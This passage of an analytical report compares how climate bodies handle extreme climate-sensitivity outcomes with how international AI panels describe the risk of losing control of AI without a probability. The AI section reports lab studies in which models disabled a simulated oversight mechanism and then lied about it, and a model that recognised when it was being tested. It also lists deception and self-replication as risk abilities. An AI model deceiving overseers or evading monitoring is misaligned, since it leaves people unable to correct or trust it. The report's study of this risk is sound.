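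| Ocean circulation change | Collapse of the Atlantic overturning, or of a smaller current system south of Greenland | 5 to 6°C colder than otherwise, or up to 2.5°C for the smaller system |
| Faster sea-level rise | Rapid ice loss in Greenland and Antarctica | 2.0 to 2.2 metres around the UK by 2100 |

For each scenario, the team first described the causes and effects, then chose illustrative numbers from existing simulations and theory. They expressed most of the effects as changes to add to the official UK climate projections of 2018, so planners could use them with data they already had. The sea-level figures come from the 95th percentile of AR6's projections that include the uncertain ice processes. The team also described extreme single months and seasons, such as a month with three times the normal rainfall.

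For the enhanced-warming scenario, the team used the most extreme result for the UK under very high emissions. They did not simply use the models with the highest ECS, because those do not necessarily produce the largest changes in the UK. High global sensitivity is therefore an imperfect guide to the worst case for a particular country.

They gave no likelihoods, citing deep uncertainty, and described every scenario only as physically plausible. The evidence for the scenarios varies widely in strength. Tambora did erupt in 1815, whereas scientists dispute whether Arctic warming weakens the jet stream. The cooling from the smaller Atlantic collapse comes from a single climate model. The label does not help a planner with money to test only two scenarios decide which to choose. Rating confidence in each scenario on the IPCC's existing scale would have shown these differences without requiring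 a probability.

The team does not seem to have picked the six scenarios for dramatic effect. Three of them make Britain colder, and the team acknowledged that the aerosol and Arctic scenarios may add little to the impacts already within the conventional range. It rejected other candidates, such as an abrupt change in the South Asian monsoon, because the direct effect on British weather would be small. That rule is sensible for testing flood defences or power lines, but it leaves out indirect effects, including the loss of food imports, which could matter more to the country than some of the weather changes.

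In the National Centre for Atmospheric Science's *Climate scientists explain*, Hawkins said the scenarios explore "the edges of physical plausibility" so that planners can stress-test their plans. The article stressed that the scenarios are not predictions. Numbers can still quickly lose their qualifications when they are summarized. The University of Reading's press release *UK's worst case climate risks laid bare for lawmakers* lists a volcanic eruption causing 2.5°C of cooling for five years. In the study, the cooling peaks at 2.5°C within nine months and shrinks to nothing by the end of the fifth year.

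The study is too recent for us to know whether planners will use all six scenarios. A follow-up dataset, *High-impact low-likelihood climate risks in the UK* (Arnell, 2026), provides risk indicators for the enhanced-warming, aerosol, volcanic, Arctic and ocean scenarios, and for global warming of 3 and 4°C by 2100. Planners can use it to compare the extreme cases with warming levels closer to those they already use.

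### The Paris workshop of November 2025

The IPCC is now deciding how to handle such cases in its seventh assessment (AR7). *A Climate Science Toolkit for High Impact‐Low Likelihood Climate Risks* (Wood, Crucifix and colleagues, 2023) called for a focused assessment of these risks in AR7, and the IPCC has since given them a chapter in the physical-science volume. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) and the IPCC held a workshop on them in Paris from 26 to 28 November 2025, days before the AR7 authors first met. The workshop report, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (WCRP and IPCC, July 2026), contains 84 recommendations, which express the participants' views and are not IPCC policy.

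The participants wanted to replace the term "low-likelihood, high-impact". They agreed that "low likelihood" falsely implies that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low, when often nobody knows it. They proposed the term "High Impact Potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe on a large scale. The new term includes slow changes, such as thawing permafrost, as well as sudden ones.

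The proposal solves the problem for ice sheets and ocean currents but does not suit climate sensitivity well. The IPCC puts the chance of an ECS above 5°C at about 5%, so a strict reading of the new definition would exclude the high-warming storylines. AR7 may need one term for outcomes scientists consider improbable and another for outcomes whose probability they cannot judge.

The workshop recommended that the AR7 authors consider storylines for tipping points and other high-impact events, particularly under deep uncertainty. Tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing on its own. Participants suggested comparing worlds with and without dieback of the Amazon rainforest or collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and adding the results to the IPCC's online atlas. They also wanted the three working groups to develop storylines together, so that one storyline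 could cover a physical change, its effects on food supplies, and the options for adapting.

Participants in the communication sessions advised scientists to begin with what people already experience and to avoid abstract doomsday stories. They suggested explaining what scientists know about an event, what is less certain and what people are doing about it. They listed two questions as unanswered: when such events might happen and how likely they are. Storylines do not answer these questions, which officials will keep asking.

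The WCRP team preparing a separate assessment of tipping points, meant to inform AR7, was considering expert elicitation to capture the uncertainty in thresholds and risks. The IPCC had declined to use formal expert elicitation for ECS in 2013.

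## Challenges to the 3°C estimate since 2021

The IPCC also has to decide in AR7 whether 3°C is still the right central value for ECS. Since 2021 researchers have published central values from 2.2 to 4.8°C. The low end comes from using new inputs in Sherwood and colleagues' calculation, and the high end from a colder reconstruction of the last ice age. Satellite measurements of Earth's energy balance have cast doubt on the climate models with the lowest sensitivity.

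### Lewis's recalculation

In 2022 Nicholas Lewis repeated the calculation by Sherwood and colleagues with a different prior and revised inputs. The median fell from 3.1 to 2.16°C, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. The probability of a value below 2°C is about 36% in the new distribution, compared with about 5% in AR6.

*Comment on “Opinion”* (Lewis, 2025) later broke the change into steps. Each row of the table adds one group of revisions to those in the rows above.

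| Revision | Median sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|
| New prior and corrected statistics | 3.23 |
| Forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, and the ratio of full ECS to effective sensitivity | 2.82 |
| AR6 values for observed warming and for forcings other than aerosols | 2.64 |
| Less cooling and more forcing in the last ice age | 2.51 |
| Newer models of the warm period three million years ago | 2.36 |
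| Weaker amplification by clouds, and a minor change to another feedback | 2.19 |
| Weaker aerosol cooling and a smaller pattern effect | 2.16 |

Lewis's statistical changes raised the estimate, so the fall in the median comes entirely from changes to the inputs. Lewis computed a prior designed to influence the result as little as possible, and corrected a sampling method that had understated how well high sensitivities fit the warming record. Lewis also found a coding error that made one uncertainty ten times too small, but it affected only the hot episode 56 million years ago, which the main results left out.

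The largest step concerns the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Modellers derive effective sensitivity by fitting a straight line to the planet's energy imbalance plotted against its warming over 150 simulated years. The slope of the line is the feedback parameter, and its value at zero warming, converted to a doubling of carbon dioxide, is the forcing.

In nearly all models the imbalance falls quickly in the first decades and more slowly afterwards. A straight line fitted to imbalance against warming therefore starts too low and gives only about 0.86 times the true forcing. Lewis argued that anyone who uses the slope of this line must also use the line's own forcing. Sherwood and colleagues had a forcing of 4.0 W/m² and a feedback parameter of 1.30 W/m² per °C from feedback physics, which gives 3.1°C. Lewis multiplied AR6's forcing of 3.93 W/m² by 0.86 to get 3.38 W/m², which gives 2.6°C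 when divided by 1.30.

Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, attributed Lewis's result to "a selective use of evidence", mainly the weaker aerosol cooling and smaller pattern effect. The last row of the table shows that these two revisions lowered the median by only 0.03°C. Sherwood and Forest also wrote that Lewis had used the historical record to rule out a high ECS, but his 90% range from that record alone was 1.2 to 7.6°C.

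In May 2025 Sherwood accepted that this explanation might have been wrong and made more specific objections, in the public discussion of a draft of Lewis's reply, *Comment on "Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025). His main objection was that the 2020 team had inferred both the forcing and the feedbacks from estimates of the equilibrium response, not from fitted lines, so scaling down only the forcing would create the inconsistency that Lewis wanted to remove. As a check, Sherwood noted that the team's estimate from feedback physics matched the climate-model median of about 3.1°C.

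That check is weaker than it looks, because two differences could cancel and still give 3.1°C. Sherwood said the team's forcing and feedback parameter were both slightly larger than the models', and an overstated forcing raises the estimate while a larger feedback parameter lowers it. The dispute depends on whether the team's figures for clouds and other feedbacks correspond to the slope of the 150-year line, as Lewis maintains. Even if Sherwood is right about this, adding the whole of that step back to Lewis's final median gives only about 2.6°C, not 3°C.

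Sherwood also accused Lewis of choosing inputs that favored a low estimate. Lewis had adopted AR6's values where they lowered the estimate, but not its stronger aerosol cooling and pattern effect. Lewis had also reduced the amplification from low clouds without raising the figure for high clouds, although newer studies no longer found that high clouds dampen warming. Lewis answered that most revisions reflected newer evidence, and that their accuracy mattered more than their direction. Without the revisions to clouds, aerosols and the pattern effect, the median would still be 2.34°C, but that figure doesn't include the upward revision for high clouds that Sherwood thought was missing.

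Sherwood and Forest argued more generally that when several ways of analysing the evidence are defensible, a researcher who picks one and ignores the others will report too narrow a range. This criticism applies to studies on both sides. Lewis's estimate of 2.16°C, for example, is below the 90% range of Sherwood and colleagues, which starts at 2.3°C, and their estimate of 3.1°C is just below the top of Lewis's range, 3.2°C. Both calculations used the same equations, so at least one of the ranges must be too narrow.

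Lewis's result reached the US government in July 2025, when the Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by five researchers including Judith Curry. They accepted AR6's decision to lower the top of the likely range to 4°C but objected to its raising the bottom to 2.5°C. They put the bottom at about 1.8°C, which is the rounded bottom of Lewis's 66% range. In September, more than 85 scientists, coordinated by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a long reply accusing the group of choosing evidence selectively. The criticism is fair on climate sensitivity. Lewis's study is serious, but a 2024 study using the same statistical framework had put the bottom of the range at 2.4°C.

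### Past climates and temperature patterns

Studies of past climates have produced the highest recent estimates and also a reason to doubt them. James Hansen's group had supplied two of the five model results in the Charney report. In 2023 he and his colleagues argued for an ECS of 4.8°C, mainly because new reconstructions indicated that the last ice age was colder than earlier assessments had assumed. In 2025 they argued for about 4.5°C.

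For a given forcing, a colder ice age implies a higher sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues put the forcing from ice sheets, dust, vegetation and greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide at 6.15 W/m², and lower carbon dioxide added roughly 2.3, for a total of about 8.4. Dividing this total by the cooling gives the feedback parameter, and dividing 4.0 W/m² by that parameter gives ECS. Some researchers treat dust and vegetation as part of the climate's response instead of as outside forcings, which removes 2.1 W/m² from the total and raises the ECS estimate.

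| Ice-age cooling (°C) | ECS, all forcings counted (°C) | ECS, dust and vegetation treated as a response (°C) | ECS, all forcings counted, with a pattern correction (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Estimates based on the same ice age can therefore range from 2.0 to 4.4°C. The last column uses a correction from *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024). Scientists had already studied the pattern effect in recent warming, but nobody had measured it for the ice age.

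The team ran atmosphere models with four reconstructions of ice-age sea temperatures, which combine chemical and fossil evidence with climate models, and then with the sea temperatures expected from doubled carbon dioxide. All five models were more sensitive to the ice-age pattern. The northern ice sheets had cooled the North Pacific and North Atlantic especially strongly, and cooler water there increases the low clouds that reflect sunlight and add to the cooling. Carbon dioxide alone does not concentrate its effect in those regions, so the planet sheds about 0.37 W/m² more heat per degree when carbon dioxide causes the warming.

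Sherwood and colleagues had adjusted the ice-age evidence the other way because they assumed that colder climates are less sensitive. Replacing that adjustment lowered the most likely sensitivity estimated from the ice age by 1.3°C, to 2.0°C. The median was 2.4°C from the ice age alone, with a 66% range of 1.7 to 3.5°C, and 2.9°C with the other lines of evidence included. Lewis noted that the finding would also have lowered the ice-age estimate in the 2022 recalculation.

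In January 2026, *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, by Cooper, Armour and colleagues, applied the method to the Pliocene, the warm period about three million years ago. New reconstructions had raised the estimate of Pliocene warming from 3°C to 4.1°C, and some researchers had concluded that ECS was 4.8°C. Dividing the Pliocene forcing of about 3.9 W/m² by 4.1°C gives a feedback parameter of 0.95. Dividing the forcing from doubled CO₂, 4.0 W/m², by 0.95 gives an ECS of 4.2°C. The pattern correction was again 0.37, which raises the parameter to 1.32 and lowers ECS to 3.0°C. The team's full calculation, which allows for uncertainty and converts to effective sensitivity, lowered the most likely value from 3.7 to 2.7°C.

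In the Pliocene, smaller ice sheets and different vegetation and land surfaces made the Southern Ocean and North Atlantic warmer than carbon dioxide alone would have. Combining the corrected evidence from both periods with the other evidence gave a median climate sensitivity of 2.8°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4°C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C. In a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, the corrections lowered the upper end of projected warming for the end of this century from 3.5 to 3.2°C.

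Both corrections depend on the same five atmosphere models and on partly overlapping reconstructions, but allowing for shared errors changed the team's final figures by less than 0.1°C. The sparse evidence from the Southern Ocean is a bigger problem. It accounts for much of the uncertainty in the Pliocene correction, and the ice-age correction could change sign if the Southern Ocean had warmed during the ice age, although the available evidence makes that improbable. The estimate also still depends on the choice of prior. With a uniform prior on sensitivity, the 2026 median is 3.1°C.

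The pattern studies count against Hansen's estimate much more than against the IPCC's, because they lower the top of the range by about 1°C and the centre by only a few tenths of a degree. Members of the team wrote in Carbon Brief's *Ice-age analysis suggests worst-case global warming is less likely* that their 2024 result supported the IPCC's central value of around 3°C. That agreement is only partly independent, because they kept the evidence on feedbacks and observed warming from Sherwood and colleagues and changed only the evidence on past climates.

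### The growing energy imbalance

Since 2001, NASA's CERES instruments have measured how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it radiates to space. The difference, called the energy imbalance, has grown. *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues, 2025) compared the measurements for 2001 to 2023 with 37 climate models.

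They first found that the growth of the imbalance alone is a poor guide to sensitivity. In a sensitive model, a warmer surface radiates much more heat, but the planet also absorbs much more sunlight as clouds, snow and ice shrink. In an insensitive model, both changes are small. Suppose one model absorbs 0.8 W/m² more sunlight each decade and radiates 0.4 W/m² more heat, while another absorbs 0.4 W/m² more sunlight and radiates no extra heat. The imbalance grows by 0.4 W/m² per decade in both.

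The team therefore examined sunlight and heat separately. The satellites recorded large changes in both, but models with an ECS below 2.5°C produced only small changes. Every model with an ECS of 2.93°C or less fell outside the satellites' range. To test whether the unusual pattern of recent ocean warming explained the mismatch, the team looked at atmosphere models supplied with the observed sea temperatures. The low-sensitivity model among these came closer to the satellite measurements but still produced much smaller changes. Aerosol pollution has also declined, which lets in more sunlight. The team calculated that the models would have to underestimate this effect by at least half for a model with an ECS of 2.5°C to match the satellites.

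In 2024, some researchers were using recent warming to reject high-sensitivity models. Sherwood and Forest objected that uncertainty about aerosols and natural variability can make a record of a few decades misleading, and that many models are likely to share the same errors. Their objection also applies to using the 23-year satellite record as evidence against low-sensitivity models. The satellites showed a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any of the 37 models, which suggests that all the models may be missing something. If so, how closely a model matches the measurements is a less reliable guide to its sensitivity.

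The result is also about models, and the real climate could have an ECS that no matching model reproduces. Taken literally, a lower limit of 2.93°C would exclude the 2.8°C central value that Cooper and colleagues published seven months later. A safer conclusion is that Myhre and colleagues have made values below 2.5°C harder to defend, which bears directly on Lewis's estimate. Forster, who coordinated the AR6 chapter, was on the team, so the study is not an outside check on the IPCC's judgement.

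The imbalance has continued to grow. According to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is increasing by a record 0.27°C per decade. A high ECS would help explain such rapid warming, but so would the decline in aerosol pollution.

### The spread of published values

| Source | Central value (°C) | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
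|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| AR6, 2021 | 3 | 2.5 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Lewis, 2022 recalculation | 2.16 | 1.75 to 2.7 | 1.55 to 3.2 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2023 | 4.8 | none given | 3.6 to 6.0 (95% range) |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9 | 2.4 to 3.5 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | 2.8 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 2.1 to 4.0 |

The published central values now span 2.6°C, more than twice the 1.2°C gap between the energy-budget estimate and the model average at the time of AR5. In 2013 different kinds of evidence gave different values, whereas researchers now draw different values from the same evidence, depending on which forcings they count and how they correct for warming patterns. The lines of evidence in Lewis's recalculation agree closely, with separate medians between 1.9 and 2.4°C. AR6's central values for its four lines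 of evidence also agreed with one another, but they were higher.

Different kinds of evidence again disagree somewhat. Evidence from the ice age, corrected for that period's temperature pattern, suggests about 2.4°C, while the satellite comparison favours models with a sensitivity above 2.9°C. The ice-age range extends above 2.9°C, however, so the two results are compatible. Every 90% range in the table includes 3°C, and only Hansen's 95% range excludes it. On this evidence the IPCC's 3°C has held, although the case for a slightly lower value is stronger than in 2021.

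Scientists disagree more about how much the uncertainty has narrowed. Cooper and colleagues report a 90% range less than 2°C wide, compared with 3°C in AR6. Sherwood and Forest were not convinced in 2024 that any study published since 2020 had significantly reduced the uncertainty, and they saw no consensus for moving the estimate up or down. Sherwood had led the assessment being challenged, but two other members of its team, Marvel and Webb, reached a similar view. They wrote in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025) that the range remains large despite recent advances in combining the evidence.

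### The state of the seventh assessment

None of the ten chapters in AR7's physical-science volume will have climate sensitivity in its title, although one in AR6 did. The closest are a chapter on advances in understanding Earth system processes and one on scenarios and projected global temperatures. High-impact outcomes, which AR6 spread over several chapters, now have Chapter 8. Its title covers abrupt changes, tipping points and "low-likelihood high impact events", a term that participants in the 2025 Paris workshop wanted to replace.

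The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) describe the drafting up to March 2026. About 650 people attended the first meeting of authors from all three working groups, in Paris from 1 to 5 December 2025. On 6 February 2026 the physical-science authors submitted a "zero-order" draft, which precedes the drafts for formal review. Invited experts and authors from the other working groups could comment on it informally from late February. The IPCC scheduled the authors' second meeting for 20 to 24 April in Santiago, Chile.

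AR6's first formal draft already contained its final ECS estimate, so AR7's first draft may be just as informative, but the IPCC usually releases drafts only when the final report is out. The schedule proposed by the IPCC's leaders would complete the physical-science volume in 2028, but governments failed to agree on it at their October 2025 session in Lima.

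## What international AI risk panels publish instead of a probability

Two international bodies now assess AI risks for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both warn that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, but neither has published a probability for this or a range like the one the IPCC gives for ECS. Instead, both describe laboratory evidence and weaknesses in oversight, and the AI Safety Report also describes how experts disagree.

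### The two bodies and their rules

Governments commissioned the AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates on capabilities and safeguards in between. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the series from the start.

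More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel's members, nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, give technical feedback, but the writers decide what to do with it, and the chair has ultimate responsibility. The lack of a probability in the report therefore reflects the writers' judgement, not a line-by-line negotiation between governments like the IPCC's.

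The UN General Assembly created its AI panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, the 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two Americans nonetheless sit on the panel. The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the AI Safety Report, although most leading AI developers are American.

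The panel's first publication was the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's mandate is to record where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. Its members decide the content themselves and work by "broad consensus", so nobody has to endorse every point. The resolution excludes military uses of AI, so any estimate the panel makes of the risk of losing control would leave out military systems.

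The two bodies share people and sources. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the AI Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that report for several of its findings. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### How the AI Safety Report's wording changed

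Experts already disagreed about whether a loss of control was plausible by the time of the 2024 interim report. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that expert opinion on the likelihood of a loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts considering it implausible, some thinking it likely to occur, and some seeing a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a longer version of this passage, which limits the question to "the next several years" and adds that experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

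In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues again wrote that opinion "varies greatly", but they described only two views. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because of its potential severity. Experts who think it likely are no longer a separate group, and the passage gives no time frame. The team did not explain why, so readers cannot tell whether opinion changed or the writers merged two groups.

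The new wording covers a wide range of probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if its consequences are bad enough. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which most governments would consider worth attention. Someone who estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000 and someone who estimates it at 50% both belong in the second group.

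The 2026 section on loss of control gives no range or confidence rating, and the executive summary is even less informative. It explains what a loss of control would be and adds that current systems lack the capabilities for it, though they are improving. Officials who read only the summary will not learn that experts disagree about whether humanity could lose control of AI, although the same summary reports that economists disagree about employment and outlines both positions. The IPCC at least put its disagreement over ECS in a footnote to the 2013 summary.

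Bengio and colleagues define loss of control more carefully than they describe its likelihood. They use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their section covers only cases in which the systems themselves undermine control, not those in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

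Even with this definition, a probability would be hard to estimate, because the scenarios vary in severity, up to human extinction, and the team does not specify how large a cost counts as extreme. Scientists who disagree about the value of ECS are at least estimating the same quantity, because it has an exact definition, but two experts who give different probabilities for losing control of AI may have different events in mind.

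The team never directly explains why it gives no number. The closest it comes is a list of missing evidence. Researchers have few detailed accounts of how a loss of control would happen, and few estimates of the uncertainty about future capabilities and behaviour. They also do not know how today's capabilities would develop into a serious risk, or how likely a model must be to undermine control before governments should require safeguards. The IPCC, by contrast, had many numerical estimates in 2013, but they did not agree.

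### Three conditions without ratings

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control instead of giving a probability. AI systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity to do so.

**Capabilities.** The team lists seven relevant abilities, including deceiving people, evading oversight and self-replicating. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other tests, models could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. The team concluded that current systems show early forms of the abilities but cannot combine them over long periods in the real world.

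That conclusion is based on research published before December 2025. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported that new models had reproduced 83% of the known software flaws in a standard test, up from 23% a year earlier. Skill at cyberattacks matters here because a system could use it to stop people from regaining control.

The second condition, a harmful tendency, could arise if someone instructs a system to escape control, or if training gives it goals its developers did not intend. Researchers trained an AI agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. This shows that a system can learn the wrong goal while appearing to learn the right one, but it is weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would resist its operators.

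The third condition depends on the people who deploy the systems. An AI system that can create new cloud servers has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. Competition may push companies to give systems wider access before adequate safeguards exist.

The team traces the disagreement among experts to these same three conditions, which makes it clearer what they disagree about. Sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. But the team does not say which condition experts disagree about most, or how likely each side thinks each one is.

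Suppose, as an invented example, that a sceptic gives each of three conditions a 10% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, and a worried expert gives each a 60% chance. The sceptic's combined probability is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and the worried expert's is about 22%. They differ by a factor of six on each condition and by a factor of 216 on the result. Readers given the separate figures could see that no single condition accounts for the gap.

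In 2021 the IPCC rated each of its conditions for an equilibrium climate sensitivity above 5°C. Bengio and colleagues assess how far current AI systems meet the first of their own three conditions, but they do not rate the chance that future systems will meet all three.

### Numbers for capabilities

The same 2026 edition does contain probabilities in its chapter on what AI may be able to do by 2030. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the team had used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions, to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

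One of the forecasts was the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Estimates rose to 18% when forecasters assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. This helps explain the disagreement, since forecasters' answers depend heavily on how capable they expect AI to become.

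In another forecast, experts gave an even chance that AI models would correctly answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported a top score of 88% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which include research-level problems. The two measures do not match exactly, but progress was clearly much faster than the median forecast. No such check is possible for the statement that expert opinion varies greatly, because no outcome would contradict it.

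The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. For each, Bengio and colleagues describe what AI systems could do, how developers would have reached that point, and a historical parallel. They compare the first scenario to aircraft speed, which rose quickly until 1960 and then levelled off, and the last to DNA sequencing, which became faster and cheaper. They consider all four plausible and found little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

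These scenarios resemble the IPCC's storylines, except that they cover mild outcomes as well as extreme ones. But they describe only capabilities, and the team does not estimate how the risk of losing control would differ between a world where progress stalls and one where AI systems match people at most cognitive work.

The teams also use trends as indicators of risk. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months, and the United Nations panel put the doubling time at four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks become 3.3 to 8 times as long in a year. Neither team converts task length into a probability of losing control.

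### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

The UN panel's statements about loss of control are firmer than the AI Safety Report's but less informative. The panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. It warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also expects control to become harder if AI systems speed up their own development.

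These statements describe the direction of the risk without giving a starting point. A probability has grown significantly if it rises from 0.1% to 1%, or from 10% to 30%. The panel does not define loss of control or specify a time period. It does not mention that some experts consider loss of control implausible, although its mandate includes recording disagreements. Its list of questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions includes the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, but not loss of control.

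The panel was much more thorough about economics. It quoted forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% in total over ten years to scenarios in which output grows tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cited a survey of forecasts by economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters. The median forecast for US productivity growth was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9 and 2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

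The elicitation also found that the experts disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI. Most of the spread in their answers remained among those who assumed the same rate of AI progress. This kind of analysis changes what a government would want to study next, and it is missing for loss of control.

Even this number is not clearly defined. In the main text, the panel describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but in a footnote it describes it as total productivity growth. If AI alone contributed 1.2% a year, productivity would be about 13% higher after ten years, more than ten times the lowest forecast. If 1.2% is the total, AI's share must be smaller, unless productivity would otherwise have stayed flat or fallen.

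The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda, not a government panel's assessment, although Singapore's government organises the conference behind it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of leading AI companies. The 2025 edition stated that experts had no consensus on the likelihood of losing control of AI, and quoted the AI Safety Report's three views. The corresponding section of the 2026 edition omits that statement.

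Instead of a probability, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) offers a qualitative account of the risk of losing control of AI. It describes assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It cites new experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them, and describes the results as early evidence about separate abilities. It also states that current systems could not cause a full loss of control.

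They also wrote of "credible fears" among scientists that some AI systems may soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. That sentence does not indicate how many scientists hold the fear or how probable they think such a spread is, though a reader may well conclude from it that the risk is near. Because the section omits the earlier statement about disagreement, it conveys more agreement than the 2025 edition did, but it gives no evidence that the sceptics have changed their minds.

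Casper and Mindermann help explain why a number is hard to produce. They define the purpose of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of harm, but the available tests can rarely rule a danger out. A model might behave worse than anything testers find. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, saw this recognition so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Nuclear safety and aviation engineers have structured methods for estimating the risk of accidents that have not yet happened, but AI developers do not yet use them widely.

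The next table compares how the three 2026 documents treat loss of control with how the IPCC treated ECS in 2013, when it withheld a best estimate.

| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations panel | Casper and Mindermann | IPCC on ECS, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI systems escape control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | none | AI systems escape control or people cede it, with no clear path to regaining it | eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles |
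| Likelihood | expert views "vary greatly" | the risk grows as AI systems gain autonomy | none | at least 66% for 1.5 to 4.5°C |
| Confidence rating | none | none | none | medium, or high with the climate models included |
| Source of disagreement | capabilities, tendencies and deployment | not discussed | not discussed | observed warming fits lower values, models fit higher ones |

Casper and Mindermann's definition includes gradual change, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and political influence. All else equal, the event they define must be at least as probable as the narrower one in the AI Safety Report, so an apparent disagreement between the two documents could come entirely from their definitions.

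The 2025 AI Safety Report mentioned experts who thought a loss of control "likely", a word that could also mislead readers used to the IPCC's scale. On that scale it means a chance of at least 66%, but some of the experts may have meant only that a loss of control was a serious possibility.

### What surveys of experts have found

Researchers have asked experts for numerical probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest well-known survey, questioning 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and publishing the results in January 2024. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute published a much smaller study in which people concerned about AI risk and sceptics spent several weeks discussing the reasons for their views.

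| Study | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Will AI cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey, different respondents | Will human inability to control AI cause the same outcome? | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024, sceptics | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 0.12% |
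| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024, concerned participants | Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? | 20% |

The two results from Grace and colleagues show how much wording matters. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the median answer to the second question should have been no higher than the median for the first, but it was twice as high. One plausible explanation is that naming a specific cause made extinction easier to imagine, though different people answered the two questions. A single survey question is therefore a poor basis for a published probability. Asking the same people several related questions would at least reveal such contradictions.

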